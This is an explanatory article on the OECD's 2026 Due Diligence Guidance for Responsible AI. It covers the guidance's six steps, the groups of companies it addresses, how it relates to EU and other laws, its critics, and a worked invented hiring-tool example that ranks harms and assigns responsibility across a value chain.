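# The OECD's six-step due diligence guidance applied to AI value chains

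## What the guidance is and which companies it covers

The OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI (the AI Guidance) gives companies voluntary recommendations for finding, preventing and repairing the harm that artificial intelligence can do to people, society and the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental forum, published it in February 2026. It is meant for companies ranging from firms that label training data to banks and shops that only buy AI software.

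### Responsible business conduct and the six steps

Responsible business conduct (RBC) is the OECD's term for avoiding and addressing the harm a business does to people, society and the environment, while contributing to sustainable development. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct (the MNE Guidelines) are governments' recommendations to companies on how to do this. According to a summary of the AI Guidance by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the MNE Guidelines cover human rights, labour rights, the environment, bribery, consumer interests, disclosure, science and technology, competition and taxation. The OECD calls actual or potential harm in any of these areas an "adverse impact".

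Under the OECD's guidance, due diligence means that a company looks for harm it may do to others, acts on what it finds and accounts for the result, for as long as it is in business. Lawyers mostly use the term for the checks a buyer makes before a purchase to protect itself. The company must also look for harm in its business relationships, which include suppliers, customers, investees and partners. How much the OECD expects of the company depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it or is only directly linked to it through someone else.

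The OECD divides the work into six steps:

1. The company builds RBC into its policies and management systems, and into its dealings with suppliers and customers.
2. It identifies and assesses the actual and potential adverse impacts of its operations, products and services.
3. It stops harm that it is doing, and prevents or mitigates harm that could follow.
4. It tracks whether it has carried out its measures and whether they work.
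5. It communicates what it has done about adverse impacts.
6. It provides remediation, or cooperates in it, where that is appropriate.

Although the steps are numbered, the OECD wants them to be "simultaneous and iterative". For instance, one of its suggestions for step 1 is to revise company policy in light of the risk assessment in step 2. A company that had not yet looked for harm would know little about what its policies should cover.

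### Where the text comes from

The MNE Guidelines are the oldest of these documents and turned 50 in mid-2026. In 2018 the OECD added the Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct (the 2018 Guidance), which set out the six steps for companies in any sector. A year later it separately adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Principles), which it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five of the principles describe what trustworthy AI should be like, under headings such as transparency, robustness and accountability, and five more recommendations concern government policy. The AI Principles give companies outcomes to aim for but no procedure for reaching them.

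Work on the MNE Guidelines and the AI Principles came together in 2023 and 2024. In 2023, governments updated the MNE Guidelines and clarified the scope of the chapter on science, technology and innovation. According to Ropes & Gray, due diligence under that chapter now covers the development, financing, sale, licensing, trade and use of technology, including the gathering and use of data. This is why the AI Guidance can address an investor or a data-labelling firm as well as a software developer. In May 2024, the OECD revised the AI Principles, and ministers instructed its Digital Policy Committee to develop "further practical guidance" on implementing them.

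The Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct and the Working Party on AI Governance oversaw the project, according to the OECD's foreword. They built on the work of an expert group of more than 100 people from governments, civil society, workers' organisations and companies of all sizes. Four advisory bodies also commented on the text: Business at OECD, the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), the civil society network OECD Watch and a civil society council on information policy. The OECD released the guidance at the India AI Impact Summit, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from the Australian government office that promotes the MNE Guidelines. The OECD reports that all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the European Union back the guidance.

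Some of the advisers were unhappy with the guidance. To keep the text from becoming outdated, the OECD chose a "risk-agnostic" approach that leaves each company to work out which harms matter most in its own case. TUAC, the union body, calls the outcome "little more than a collection of broadly available information" in a statement from the day of publication, *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* is more favourable. The network welcomes the six steps, the breadth of companies covered and the emphasis on engagement, but it too regrets the lack of a list of harms, and says the OECD should have named governments as possible misusers of AI.

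The OECD guidance does cover risks to people at work, although TUAC objects that it makes no reference to them. It lists recruitment and the management of workers among high-risk uses, and one of its scenarios concerns a warehouse operator that uses surveillance software to identify and dismiss union organisers. TUAC makes a stronger point in asking for concrete actions for specific harms, which a union could compare with a company's practice to show where it falls short. General wording will go out of date more slowly, but it is much harder to hold a company to it.

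### Three groups of companies

The OECD sorts companies in the AI value chain into three groups, and a hypothetical hiring tool could involve one company from each. A data firm pays people to label old CVs, a software company trains a ranking model on the labels and sells access to it, and a retailer uses the model to sort job applications.

The data firm is an input supplier (Group 1). This group includes anyone who provides data, annotation, code or evaluation measures for AI development. It also includes cloud and computing power providers, digital labour platforms, app stores, chip manufacturers, and banks and venture funds that provide capital.

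The software company is in Group 2, the developers and operators, who plan, build, adapt, test, release, run or monitor AI systems. Releasing a system as open-source software also counts as a Group 2 activity.

The retailer is a user company (Group 3). These companies can come from any sector, and the OECD asks them to treat AI as one item in a wider due diligence process. If the factories that make a retailer's clothes pose significant risks and its software does not, the retailer may reasonably address the factories first.

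A company can belong to more than one group, because the groups describe activities. Some developers design their own chips, or collect and label their own data. The retailer could also fall into Group 2 if it modified an existing model for its own hiring and put the new version into service. The OECD attaches many of its suggestions to a particular group, and most of those concern Group 2. Input suppliers and user companies get less specific guidance, though the OECD still expects them to deal with harm that they themselves may cause.

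The AI Guidance covers semiconductor manufacturers as input suppliers, but it does not cover the supply chains behind the hardware, such as the mining of raw materials and the manufacture of components. For those, the OECD refers companies to its separate guidance on minerals and to a publication on electronics and vehicle manufacturing, so a chip maker needs at least two OECD texts to cover its business. The MNE Guidelines deliberately do not define "multinational" precisely. The main factors are whether a company's structure or activities are international, and its commercial form and purpose.

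The OECD and the EU use "deploy" differently. In the AI Principles, and so in the AI Guidance, to "deploy" a system means to make it available for use. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines a "deployer" as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. In the hiring case, the software company deploys the model in the OECD's sense, but the retailer is the deployer in the EU's. A retailer's compliance officer who knows only the EU term could easily follow the wrong set of suggestions. The OECD acknowledges the difference in an endnote and says the EU's deployer is closest to its own Group 3.

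### A voluntary text among binding ones

Governments have committed to promoting the MNE Guidelines and their due diligence framework, and they maintain offices, called National Contact Points, that hear complaints against companies. The framework is voluntary for companies. It may go beyond legal requirements, but companies' first obligation is to obey domestic law. Where a law conflicts with the MNE Guidelines, the OECD hopes due diligence will help companies honour the guidelines as fully as they can. The OECD notes that lawmakers increasingly write such due diligence expectations into binding rules, but it warns companies not to treat the AI Guidance "as a blueprint for compliance".

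What it offers them is a set of cross-references. Each step opens with a table that lists related provisions in other frameworks, about 20 in all by Ropes & Gray's count. Some are laws, others are technical standards or voluntary codes. A few entries for the first two steps give the flavour:

| Framework | Step 1: policies and management | Step 2: identifying and assessing harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Art. 9(1)–(3), risk management; Art. 17(1), quality management | Art. 9(2), known and foreseeable risks; Art. 55(1), general-purpose models with systemic risk |
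| EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive | Art. 7 | Arts. 8 and 9 |
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | Principles 15 and 16 | Principles 17 and 18 |
| US NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Govern | Govern 1 and 4; Map 1–5 |
| Korea AI Basic Act | Art. 34 | Arts. 32, 33 and 35 |
| Singapore AI Verify Testing Framework | 1.1.1–9.6.3 | 4.1.1–4.3.1 |

A company that already runs a risk management system under the EU AI Act can use the table to see which OECD step that work relates to. It cannot conclude that it has completed the step, because the scope and nature of the expectations differ, and the OECD says the table "is not an equivalency framework". The entries also vary in precision, so a reference to Article 7 is easy to follow up but the range 1.1.1 to 9.6.3 gives a reader very little help.

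The tables show matches but give little information about gaps. The OECD states in its summary that other frameworks cover stakeholder engagement and remediation less fully. OECD Watch would have liked it to describe those gaps for each framework.

Both EU laws in the table have changed since the OECD drew it up. A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The briefing dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May 2026, whereas Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and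 a Frozen Problem*, places the Parliament's vote in June. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give Brussels more time.

The delay applies to the hiring tool, because recruitment falls under Annex III and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The software company and the retailer will not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for the tool until December 2027. They can carry out the OECD's six steps in the meantime, but the Act does not require them to.

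The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is closer to the OECD's approach, since it requires large companies to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment across their value chains. According to the European Commission, it has been in force since July 2024, but the EU cut it back in February 2026, the same month the AI Guidance came out. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, it now covers EU companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in net turnover, and non-EU companies with €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. Separate criteria apply to some franchising and licensing businesses. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law and will apply most of it from 26 July 2029, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

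The revision also removed the requirement that member states make companies civilly liable for breaching their human rights due diligence duties. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that member states should introduce such liability anyway. Most companies that the AI Guidance addresses will be too small for the directive to cover. For these companies, the OECD's due diligence expectations will stay voluntary unless another law makes them binding.

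### Engaging the people at risk

The guidance calls for stakeholder engagement at all six steps. The OECD uses "stakeholders" to mean people or groups, or their legitimate representatives, whose rights or interests a company's AI activities affect or could affect. In the hiring case, these would include the people who label the CVs and the applicants the model ranks. In other cases, they might be authors whose work was used in the training data, or residents near a data centre.

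The OECD defines engagement as "meaningful" when it is two-way, in good faith and responsive to stakeholders' views. The company gives stakeholders timely, truthful and complete information and hears them before making major decisions that may affect them. A survey of applicants after the retailer had signed a five-year contract for the software would not meet this definition. The OECD suggests involving stakeholders at many points, from the first talks about a product's purpose through dataset curation and testing to evaluation after release. It argues that companies also benefit. A developer of medical AI, for example, might learn from doctors and patients that they value an interpretable system over a small gain in accuracy. A company may limit what it discloses because of trade secrets, but it is still expected to make a good-faith effort.

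The OECD makes a large concession to companies with hundreds of AI systems, which may find it unfeasible to consult people at several stages of each one. These companies can engage at a higher level and apply the lessons to individual products. The OECD accepts that engagement on a specific product may be practical only in "certain high-risk contexts". This is realistic, but it gives the biggest developers, whose systems reach the most people, the best excuse for general consultations that never address a particular product. The OECD does ask companies to give priority to those most likely to suffer harm and to make special efforts to reach the most vulnerable.

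TUAC thinks the approach stops at information and consultation. It says the OECD never mentions that stakeholders should actively monitor risks and take part in decisions on mitigation. The claim about monitoring is too strong, because one suggestion under step 1 is a plan that lets stakeholders "assess and monitor" how the company carries out its RBC processes. Monitoring a process, however, gives workers much less influence than a say in its outcome would. TUAC also wanted the OECD to acknowledge that collective agreements can regulate AI. In its passage on engagement, the OECD mentions only the right of workers to form and join unions.

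### What the OECD asks of small firms

The OECD expects small and medium-sized companies to carry out due diligence like any other company, but it acknowledges that a start-up still looking for funding has little money to spend on it and little influence over its suppliers and customers. It encourages small companies to pool resources through industry initiatives, within the limits of competition law, and larger companies to support the small firms they do business with. If a firm is unsure whether working with competitors is lawful, it can ask the competition authority.

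The amount of due diligence a company does should be proportionate to its size, its involvement in the harm and the severity of that harm. Being small justifies doing less, but the other two factors may not. For example, a start-up with ten employees whose model helps judges decide on prison sentences has a small budget, but its product can do very severe harm. The OECD gives no formula for weighing a company's limited resources against the severity of the harm.

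## Setting policy, finding possible harms and ranking them

### Step 1: a policy and people to carry it out

In the first step, the OECD asks a company to write a policy that adopts the AI Principles and the MNE Guidelines and includes a plan for due diligence. It suggests that workers and other stakeholders help draft the policy, and that the company publish it where appropriate, in local languages if needed. The wording should leave room for new technology but be "precise enough to provide guidance to operational teams".

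Risk thresholds are probably the most effective way to meet that last demand. The company decides in advance what counts as low, medium or high severity and likelihood, and how it will respond to each level. The OECD proposes no figures, but a retailer might decide to refer a hiring tool to senior management if the gap between age groups exceeds five percentage points. Without a figure like that, someone has to argue from scratch that a gap matters, quite possibly against the colleague who bought the software.

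Senior managers oversee AI due diligence, and the board takes responsibility for responsible business conduct in AI more broadly. Below them, the OECD wants clear duties for the staff whose decisions most affect the risk, such as developers, people who gather or label data, and software buyers. Appraisals can reward staff for saving energy or working with stakeholders. Some companies may soon have fewer people to do this work. *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (Petterson, 2026) cites a 2025 McKinsey survey of organisations that regularly use AI, in which 17% of respondents had seen staff numbers fall in risk, legal and compliance, and 26% expected a fall in the following year.

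The company also needs a register of its AI systems, with the known risks of each. This may be simple for a developer, but in a retailer the personnel, marketing and customer service departments may each have bought tools without telling the others. The OECD also recommends plans for handling incidents and retiring systems safely, and a complaint or whistleblower procedure, which can be an existing one. A recruiter who notices that hardly anyone over 50 reaches an interview should be able to report it without going through the manager who chose the tool.

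The last part of step 1 concerns suppliers and customers. The company tells them what it expects, screens them before doing business where feasible, and considers training for smaller firms. It also examines its own purchasing, because a buyer that insists on very cheap labelled data makes it hard for the data firm to pay its annotators properly. The OECD's 2018 Guidance also suggests writing RBC conditions into contracts. The AI Guidance omits this from step 1 and mentions contract requirements under step 2, for developers' sales partners. The retailer would be better off following the older text, because it will have much less power to demand test results once it has signed.

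According to the OECD's *Large companies need to turn commitments to responsible business conduct into action* (2026), 69% of large listed companies have policies and management systems for responsible business conduct (RBC), but far fewer report acting to identify and address harm. The figure comes from the OECD's *Responsible Business Outlook 2026*, which finds the gap especially wide for human rights and supply chains. Only 8% of companies report engaging stakeholders specifically on human rights, according to ERI's *OECD Responsible Business Outlook 2026* (2026), a summary of the same study. These figures cover RBC in general, so the share of companies that act on AI harms could be higher or lower.

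People inside a company can fairly easily tell when its policy has no effect in practice. Its buyers cannot name the person who approves AI tools, and the register omits software that staff use every day. Above all, nobody can point to a purchase the company delayed or a sale it refused because of the policy.

### Step 2: looking for harm

The harm that due diligence looks for may pose little danger to the company. In the OECD's 2026 Outlook, the share of companies reporting a significant negative impact on an issue often exceeds the share that see it as a material financial risk, for example on workers, water and biodiversity. A retailer that lists only financial risks might well overlook applicants rejected by a tool, few of whom will ever learn why.

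The search for possible harms starts with scoping, a broad first look at where serious harm is most likely. The OECD asks different things of the three groups. It asks input suppliers to find out which of their customers or investees develop AI, and what kinds of system they are building. It asks user companies to list every use of AI across their departments and identify the firms behind the tools.

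Developers and operators have the longest list of factors to consider. These include who will use the system, for what purpose and in which country, where the data and labelling came from, how people might foreseeably misuse the system, and whether it is competent at its task. Developers and operators also consider how systems interact, since two that are harmless separately may do damage together. For example, a CV-ranking tool connected to a program that sends automatic rejections could turn away thousands of people before any recruiter looked at the results. For evidence, the OECD points developers to incident databases, court cases, regulators, trade unions, the communities at risk and complaints the company has received.

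A company with many systems cannot study all of them closely. The OECD suggests a short questionnaire for every new system, with closer study for any that show signs of high risk. The wording of the questions matters. If the form asks whether a tool "makes decisions about people", the retailer's buyer may truthfully answer no, because the tool only ranks applicants and a recruiter makes the decision. If it asked whether the tool influences who gets an interview, the buyer would have to answer yes.

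The OECD's list of high-risk uses, taken from the EU AI Act and a G7 code of conduct, helps with writing such questions. It contains:

- uses that could help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- critical infrastructure, such as transport
- education and training, such as exam scoring
- mental health advice and companionship, particularly for minors and other vulnerable people
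- recruitment and the management of workers
- access to essential services, such as healthcare and credit
- law enforcement and justice
- migration, asylum and border control.

Developers do most of the closer study that follows. They list the laws and standards that apply, review test results and check how people will use and oversee the output. The OECD also wants them to test their measuring tools. A bias test that uses only the CVs of recent graduates, for example, would not detect age bias. Developers also look for security and privacy weaknesses, including poisoned training data (data that someone has manipulated to change the model's behaviour) and attacks that extract facts about people in the training set. They consult the people the system may affect.

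Developers should examine their customers as well. The OECD suggests criteria for flagging high-risk sales. Staff investigate these sales before approving them, while low-risk sales go ahead as usual.

Input suppliers and user companies ask the developer which harms it has found, how it ranked them, what it has done about them and with what results, and whether it has helped to repair any damage. If the answers lack detail, the OECD refers them to academic studies, safety ratings and reports by campaign groups, but they should keep pressing the developer to disclose more. The retailer has an advantage because it can compare its own applicants with the tool's results.

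### Why a general-purpose model forces a choice

The developer of a general-purpose model may be linked to harm through hundreds or thousands of business customers. If it had 5,000 customers and needed two working days to review each one, the reviews would take 10,000 working days, or about 45 people working full-time for a year. By the end, some customers would have found new uses for the model.

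The MNE Guidelines encourage companies with many business relationships to identify the general areas of greatest risk and begin there. An AI developer could sort its customers by how they use its AI and look first at hiring, credit and policing, but to do this it has to know what its customers do. If it has filed a maker of hiring software under "business services", it may not review that customer for years.

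Teixeira de Freitas (2024), in *Prioritisation under Value Chain Due Diligence*, separates this choice of where to look from the later choice of which harm to address first. Both are legitimate when a company cannot do everything at once, but in choosing where to look, the company must find the high-risk areas for every subject that due diligence covers. It cannot study human rights closely and ignore the environment. Where the law requires due diligence, a company that fails to examine an obviously risky area may be in breach even if no harm follows.

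### Four factors for ranking harm

The OECD ranks harms by severity and likelihood, and divides severity into scale, scope and irremediability. The AI Guidance illustrates each factor:

| Factor | Meaning | Examples from the AI Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How grave the harm is | AI determines the length of criminal sentences; someone generates explicit images of a person for blackmail |
| Scope | How far it reaches | Data centres use too much water where supplies are at risk; a biased welfare system leads to thousands of families losing aid |
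| Irremediability | How far it is impossible to undo | A chatbot recommends self-harm |
| Likelihood | How probable it is | Many reports describe misuse of similar systems; 20% of a chatbot's users report violent content |

According to the 2018 Guidance, one factor is enough to make a harm severe, although grave or widespread harm is often also hard to undo. For example, a prison sentence that is longer than it should be is a grave harm even if it affects only one person, and no remedy can restore the lost years.

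The AI Guidance does not settle how to weigh a rare but severe harm against a frequent, milder one. The OECD expects a company to monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. For human rights, however, the 2018 Guidance makes severity the "predominant factor" in ranking. In its example, a natural disaster at a power facility could kill people. The company may put protective measures first even if a disaster is less likely than other problems, because a late response can make harm irreparable. The AI Guidance does not repeat this rule in its passages on ranking, but the rule still matters for AI because the OECD wants companies to use the two texts together.

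### Ranking three harms in an invented hiring case

This example and its figures are invented. A retailer receives 50,000 job applications a year and screens them with a tool that a vendor built on another firm's model. For simplicity, all applicants are equally qualified. The tool passes 30% of the 40,000 applicants under 50, but 18% of the 10,000 aged 50 or over. At the younger group's rate, 3,000 older applicants would have passed instead of 1,800, so the lower rate excludes 1,200 people a year.

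The retailer also estimates a 2% chance each year that a leak will expose all 50,000 application files. It then learns that 40 people who labelled data for the model earned too little to meet their basic needs.

A manager might rank the harms by multiplying likelihood by the number of people affected. The age gap would come first at 1 × 1,200 = 1,200, since it is already happening, followed by the leak at 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 and the annotators at 40.

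The top two could easily swap places. If the chance of a leak were 2.5%, the leak would score 1,250 and move into first place, and hardly any company can estimate such a chance to within half a percentage point. The figure of 1,200 also assumes that the retailer could pass more people in total. If it has room for only the 13,800 who pass now, equal treatment would mean a pass rate of 27.6% for everyone. Then 2,760 older applicants would pass, the loss would fall to 960, and the leak would come first.

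Better estimates would not solve the main problem, which is that the sum leaves out most of what the OECD means by severity. It counts an exposed address as equal to a lost chance of a job, and gives no weight to whether anyone can undo the harm. It also gives likelihood as much weight as headcount, although severity should predominate for human rights. The retailer learns more from setting the factors side by side:

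| Invented harm | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age gap | Lost chance of a job and income | About 1,200 people a year | Partial: the retailer can reconsider people, but many jobs have gone | Already happening |
| Leak | Exposed personal details, possible fraud | 50,000 people at once | High: nobody can recall copied files | 2% a year |
| Low pay | Wages below basic needs | 40 people | Lower: back pay repairs much of it | Already happening |

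On these facts, the age gap should probably come first because it costs people income, recurs with every round of hiring, and becomes harder to remedy with each vacancy filled. Second place is harder to decide, because the leak could affect far more people and would be almost impossible to reverse, but the annotators are already short of money.

Harms are even harder to compare across different fields. Teixeira de Freitas points out that companies measure severity differently for human rights and for the environment, and that likelihood carries less weight for human rights. If the tool's data centre also strained a town's water supply, the retailer would have no accepted method for ranking that harm against the age gap.

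The ranking matters only for harms the retailer cannot tackle at once. The 2018 Guidance tells companies to look first for what they can address immediately, at least in part, and to prioritise harm they are causing or contributing to. The retailer could delete old application files and ask the vendor about annotators' pay in the same week it starts investigating the age gap.

Reasonable people could rank these harms differently, so the retailer must be able to defend its reasons. The OECD expects a credible process and progress against dated targets, and says that openness about the criteria makes the process more credible. A good record would contain the evidence for each figure, including for the choice between 1,200 and 960, and an assessment of all four factors for each harm. It would also list the applicants' and workers' representatives the retailer consulted, any disagreement, when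 the retailer will deal with the lower-ranked harms, and what new facts would change the order. Teixeira de Freitas observes that a company that justifies its ranking can then be held to account for it, so cautious company lawyers have a reason to record as little as possible.

### The dispute over a missing list of harms

A real retailer would have to find the harms that the example takes as given, which is why the missing list of harms matters to the critics. OECD Watch wanted the list to cover human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society, with examples. TUAC asked for concrete actions and also wanted the OECD to stress that AI must comply with the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work.

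The OECD chose its "risk-agnostic approach" so that the text would not become outdated. It also notes that understanding of AI risks is still developing and that existing frameworks already describe many of them. This reasoning has some merit, since a list of risks from 2018 would probably not have mentioned chatbots that encourage self-harm, and a company might treat any list as complete.

However, the OECD's earlier work weakens the argument. The 2018 Guidance has a table of example harms, described as illustrative and not exhaustive. It includes employment discrimination and wages that do not meet workers' basic needs, and so covers two of the three harms in the hiring case eight years later. On the day it published the AI Guidance, the OECD ran a blog post that named low wages and psychological distress among data workers, the energy and water use of data centres, leaks of memorised personal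 data, and deepfakes. The OECD could easily have added a similar list in an annex, marked as open to revision. The list of high-risk uses is a poor substitute, because a retailer can learn from it that CV-sorting is risky but not that it should test for age bias.

Business at OECD, which represents employers, takes a position on responsible business conduct in general that is closer to the OECD's choice than to the critics' view. It argues that voluntary, risk-based principles work because companies can adapt them to their circumstances. It sees due diligence as a standard of effort and continuous improvement that doesn't guarantee a company will prevent every harm. The OECD likewise calls due diligence "a standard of improvement". Both views are compatible with a list of examples, which would leave companies just as free to set their own priorities.

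In February 2026 the OECD promised an online tool for later that year, with use cases and updates on new frameworks, which was meant to fill part of the gap. The Australian contact point, AusNCP, said it would launch in the anniversary week of the MNE Guidelines, from 29 June to 3 July. The programme for the main event, the OECD's *50th Anniversary OECD Global Forum on Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), listed the launch of two reports but no AI tool. The OECD's *Responsible business for a world in transition* (2026), written after that week, does not mention the tool either. In early December there was still no public sign of a launch. OECD Watch plans to press for use cases on the leading risks and types of company, so the dispute over the list may well start again when the OECD chooses the use cases.

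## Deciding who is responsible and what each company must do

Once a company has ranked the harms it has found, it has to work out its own part in each of them. The OECD distinguishes three degrees of involvement, which bring different duties:

| Involvement | When it applies | The company's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Its own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and repair any damage |
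| Contribute | It produces the harm together with others, or it leads, helps or encourages someone else to do it | Stop or prevent its own part, repair that part, and use leverage to reduce what remains |
| Directly linked | A business relationship does the harm, and the harm is connected to the company's operations, products or services | Use leverage to get the business relationship to prevent or reduce the harm |

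Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. Companies that cause a harm or contribute to it are expected to repair it, which can be expensive, while companies that are only directly linked to it are not. Legal liability depends on domestic law, not on these categories.

A company can be directly linked to harm caused by a firm it has no contract with. The OECD gives the example of a company whose products contain cobalt mined by children. The company is directly linked to the child labour even if a trader and a smelter are between it and the mine in the supply chain.

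A contribution to harm has to be substantial. The 2018 Guidance suggests asking how far the company encouraged the harm or raised the risk of it, how far it knew or should have known, and how far its own measures reduced the risk. In one of its examples, a retailer sets delivery dates it knows a factory cannot meet, and restricts subcontracting. The retailer may be contributing to excessive overtime at the factory if it does nothing to lower that risk. Merely creating "the general conditions" in which someone else could do harm does not necessarily count as a contribution.

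### How the categories apply to AI

The OECD illustrates the categories with hypothetical AI companies. Company V trains a generative model on its subscribers' private data, including their prompts, without properly informing them. It also fails to stop the model from leaking the data. Company V causes the privacy harm because it controls the data, the training and the safeguards, and the harm can occur without anyone else doing something wrong.

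In the warehouse scenario, Company X makes surveillance software that draws on cameras, emails and chat tools to flag workers who show signs of fatigue or often make negative remarks about their employer. It sells the software to a warehouse operator that has reportedly been fined for union busting and for monitoring workers without their consent. When the operator uses the software to dismiss suspected union organisers, Company X is contributing to the harm, because it designed a product whose intended use was likely to do harm, did not include sufficient safeguards and sold it to a customer with a bad record.

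A university then gets access to the same software to study productivity, but also uses it to monitor its own staff without their consent. The OECD finds that Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the university's stated purpose was unlikely to cause harm and the university was not an obvious risk.

The software is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on what Company X could have learned about its customer before the sale. This gives developers a good reason to check their customers, but it is lenient on Company X. Any employer, including a university, could misuse software that flags criticism of an employer. Company X could have allowed the university to use the software only on people who had agreed to join the study. Company X would presumably still be directly linked to the misuse, so it would have to use its leverage once it found out.

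In the last scenario, Company Y is developing a system to detect skin cancer and buys labelled images from a supplier, Company B. Many of Company B's workers say that looking at thousands of images, some of them graphic, has damaged their mental health, and Company B offers them no support. Company Y is directly linked to this harm. If it keeps buying and does nothing, the link may become a contribution "over time", though the OECD does not say how much time. Each new order pays for more of the same work, and after the first reports Company Y can no longer claim it didn't know about the harm. A dated plan with Company B to provide counselling would count in Company Y's favour.

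On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against Scale AI, whose Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelance workers who train AI systems. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* alleges that the company tracks workers invasively and makes them pass a biometric check before they can earn money. noyb names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale AI's customers. If the allegations are true, Scale AI is causing the harm, and any customer whose work was done under these conditions is in Company Y's position. Customers now have reason to ask Scale AI about its practices, and those that ignore the complaints will find it harder to argue later that they were only linked to the harm.

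### Dividing responsibility in the hiring case

The hypothetical hiring case involves four companies, including the firm that employed the annotators. The OECD has not ruled on a case like this, so the table gives only the author's interpretation of the OECD's definitions. The table assumes that the retailer stores the application files itself.

| Harm | Retailer | Tool vendor | Model developer | Annotation firm |
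|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age gap | Causes | Contributes, if it did not test for age bias | Directly linked | Directly linked; contributes if it knowingly supplied biased labels |
| Possible leak | Would cause | Would contribute, if its software has the weak point | Not involved | Not involved |
| Annotators' low pay | Directly linked | Directly linked | Directly linked; contributes if its prices rule out decent pay | Causes |

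The retailer seems to have caused the age gap, since discriminatory hiring is one of the OECD's examples of causing harm, and the retailer chose the tool and decides whom to interview. It might argue that the vendor's tool produced the gap and that the two companies therefore contributed to it jointly. But this would change little for the retailer, because a contributor also has to stop its part and help repair the damage.

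The vendor's position depends more on its conduct. If it had measured the age gap, warned the retailer and offered a corrected version that the retailer never installed, it would have a good case that it was only directly linked to the harm. If it had seen the gap in its test results and said nothing, it could hardly deny contributing.

The retailer is linked to the annotators' low pay as the cobalt buyer is linked to the mine. It has very little influence over the annotation firm because there are two companies between them. The OECD says that responsibility does not shift from those who cause or contribute to a harm to the companies linked to it. The retailer should ask the vendor about pay, but it does not owe the annotators back wages.

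### Doubts about general-purpose and open-weight models

These categories are easiest to apply to a product with one main use. A general-purpose model can help write a job advertisement or a fraudulent email, and its developer may not know which. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), a guide from a sustainable-business organisation, classes a developer as linked to the harm when bad actors trick its chatbot into producing disinformation despite robust protections. It classes a supplier that knowingly provides toxic and discriminatory training data as contributing to the resulting discrimination.

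Most models probably fall somewhere between a well-protected chatbot and data known to be toxic. BSR draws on the UN's B-Tech Project, which applies human rights standards to technology companies. B-Tech says a company facilitates harm if it adds to the conditions that enable someone else to cause it. Almost any capable model does that, but the OECD said in 2018 that creating general conditions may not be enough. B-Tech's examples are narrower than its wording, such as customising a product in a way that makes misuse more likely.

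BSR also treats a company as a contributor if it knew or should have known about a harm and took no action. Whether the developer of a general-purpose model counts as a contributor may therefore depend on the quality of its safeguards. BSR admits that the line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it "can be blurred".

Foreseeability is also hard to apply. If one customer in 1,000 misused a model, a developer with 5,000 customers could expect about five to misuse it but could not predict which ones. The OECD does not explain whether foreseeing misuse in general is enough. It probably should be for severe harms, since otherwise a developer's responsibility would shrink as it gained customers.

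Responsibility is least clear for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Their developers belong to the OECD's Group 2. But a company is directly linked to a harm only through a business relationship, and it is unclear whether an anonymous download creates one. If it doesn't, the developer either contributed to the harm or was not involved in it. None of the OECD's scenarios covers this case.

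Some scholars compare what each company can foresee and control. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that the risks introduced by companies that modify someone else's model may be easier to foresee. It finds some value in combining safety tests by the original developer with clear limits for those who adapt the model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an article on how the Act divides duties, distinguishes fine-tuners, who retrain a model, from integrators, who build it into products. It bases its analysis on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The OECD's test for contribution does not include benefit, although benefit would matter for a developer that profits from a model it can no longer control.

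The UN has covered the two ends of the chain in separate reports. In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights explained how the UN Guiding Principles apply to states and businesses that buy or use AI without developing it. The UN human rights office covered technology companies, including those that design and develop AI, in a report summarised by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The retailer can use the first report and the model developer the second, but a tool vendor that adapts another firm's model falls partly under both.

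It is most sensible to judge developers of open-weight models by what they did before release, when they still had control. A developer that skipped feasible tests for a severe and foreseeable misuse would be contributing to the harm, even if it never learned who downloaded the model.

### Step 3: what developers can do

In step 3, a company acts on these duties. The OECD regards preventing harm as the main goal, and mitigation as the response to harm that occurs anyway. If a harmful activity is difficult to stop at once, for example because of a long contract, the company can draw up a roadmap for stopping it in stages.

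Developers can start with their data. The OECD suggests checking it for wrong labels and poorly represented groups, and dealing with any harm done in collecting or annotating it. The hiring vendor might find that hardly any of the CVs labelled "strong" came from people over 50, and have a sample relabelled before retraining the tool. A developer that is not confident it can make a model safe at the planned size could train a smaller one first.

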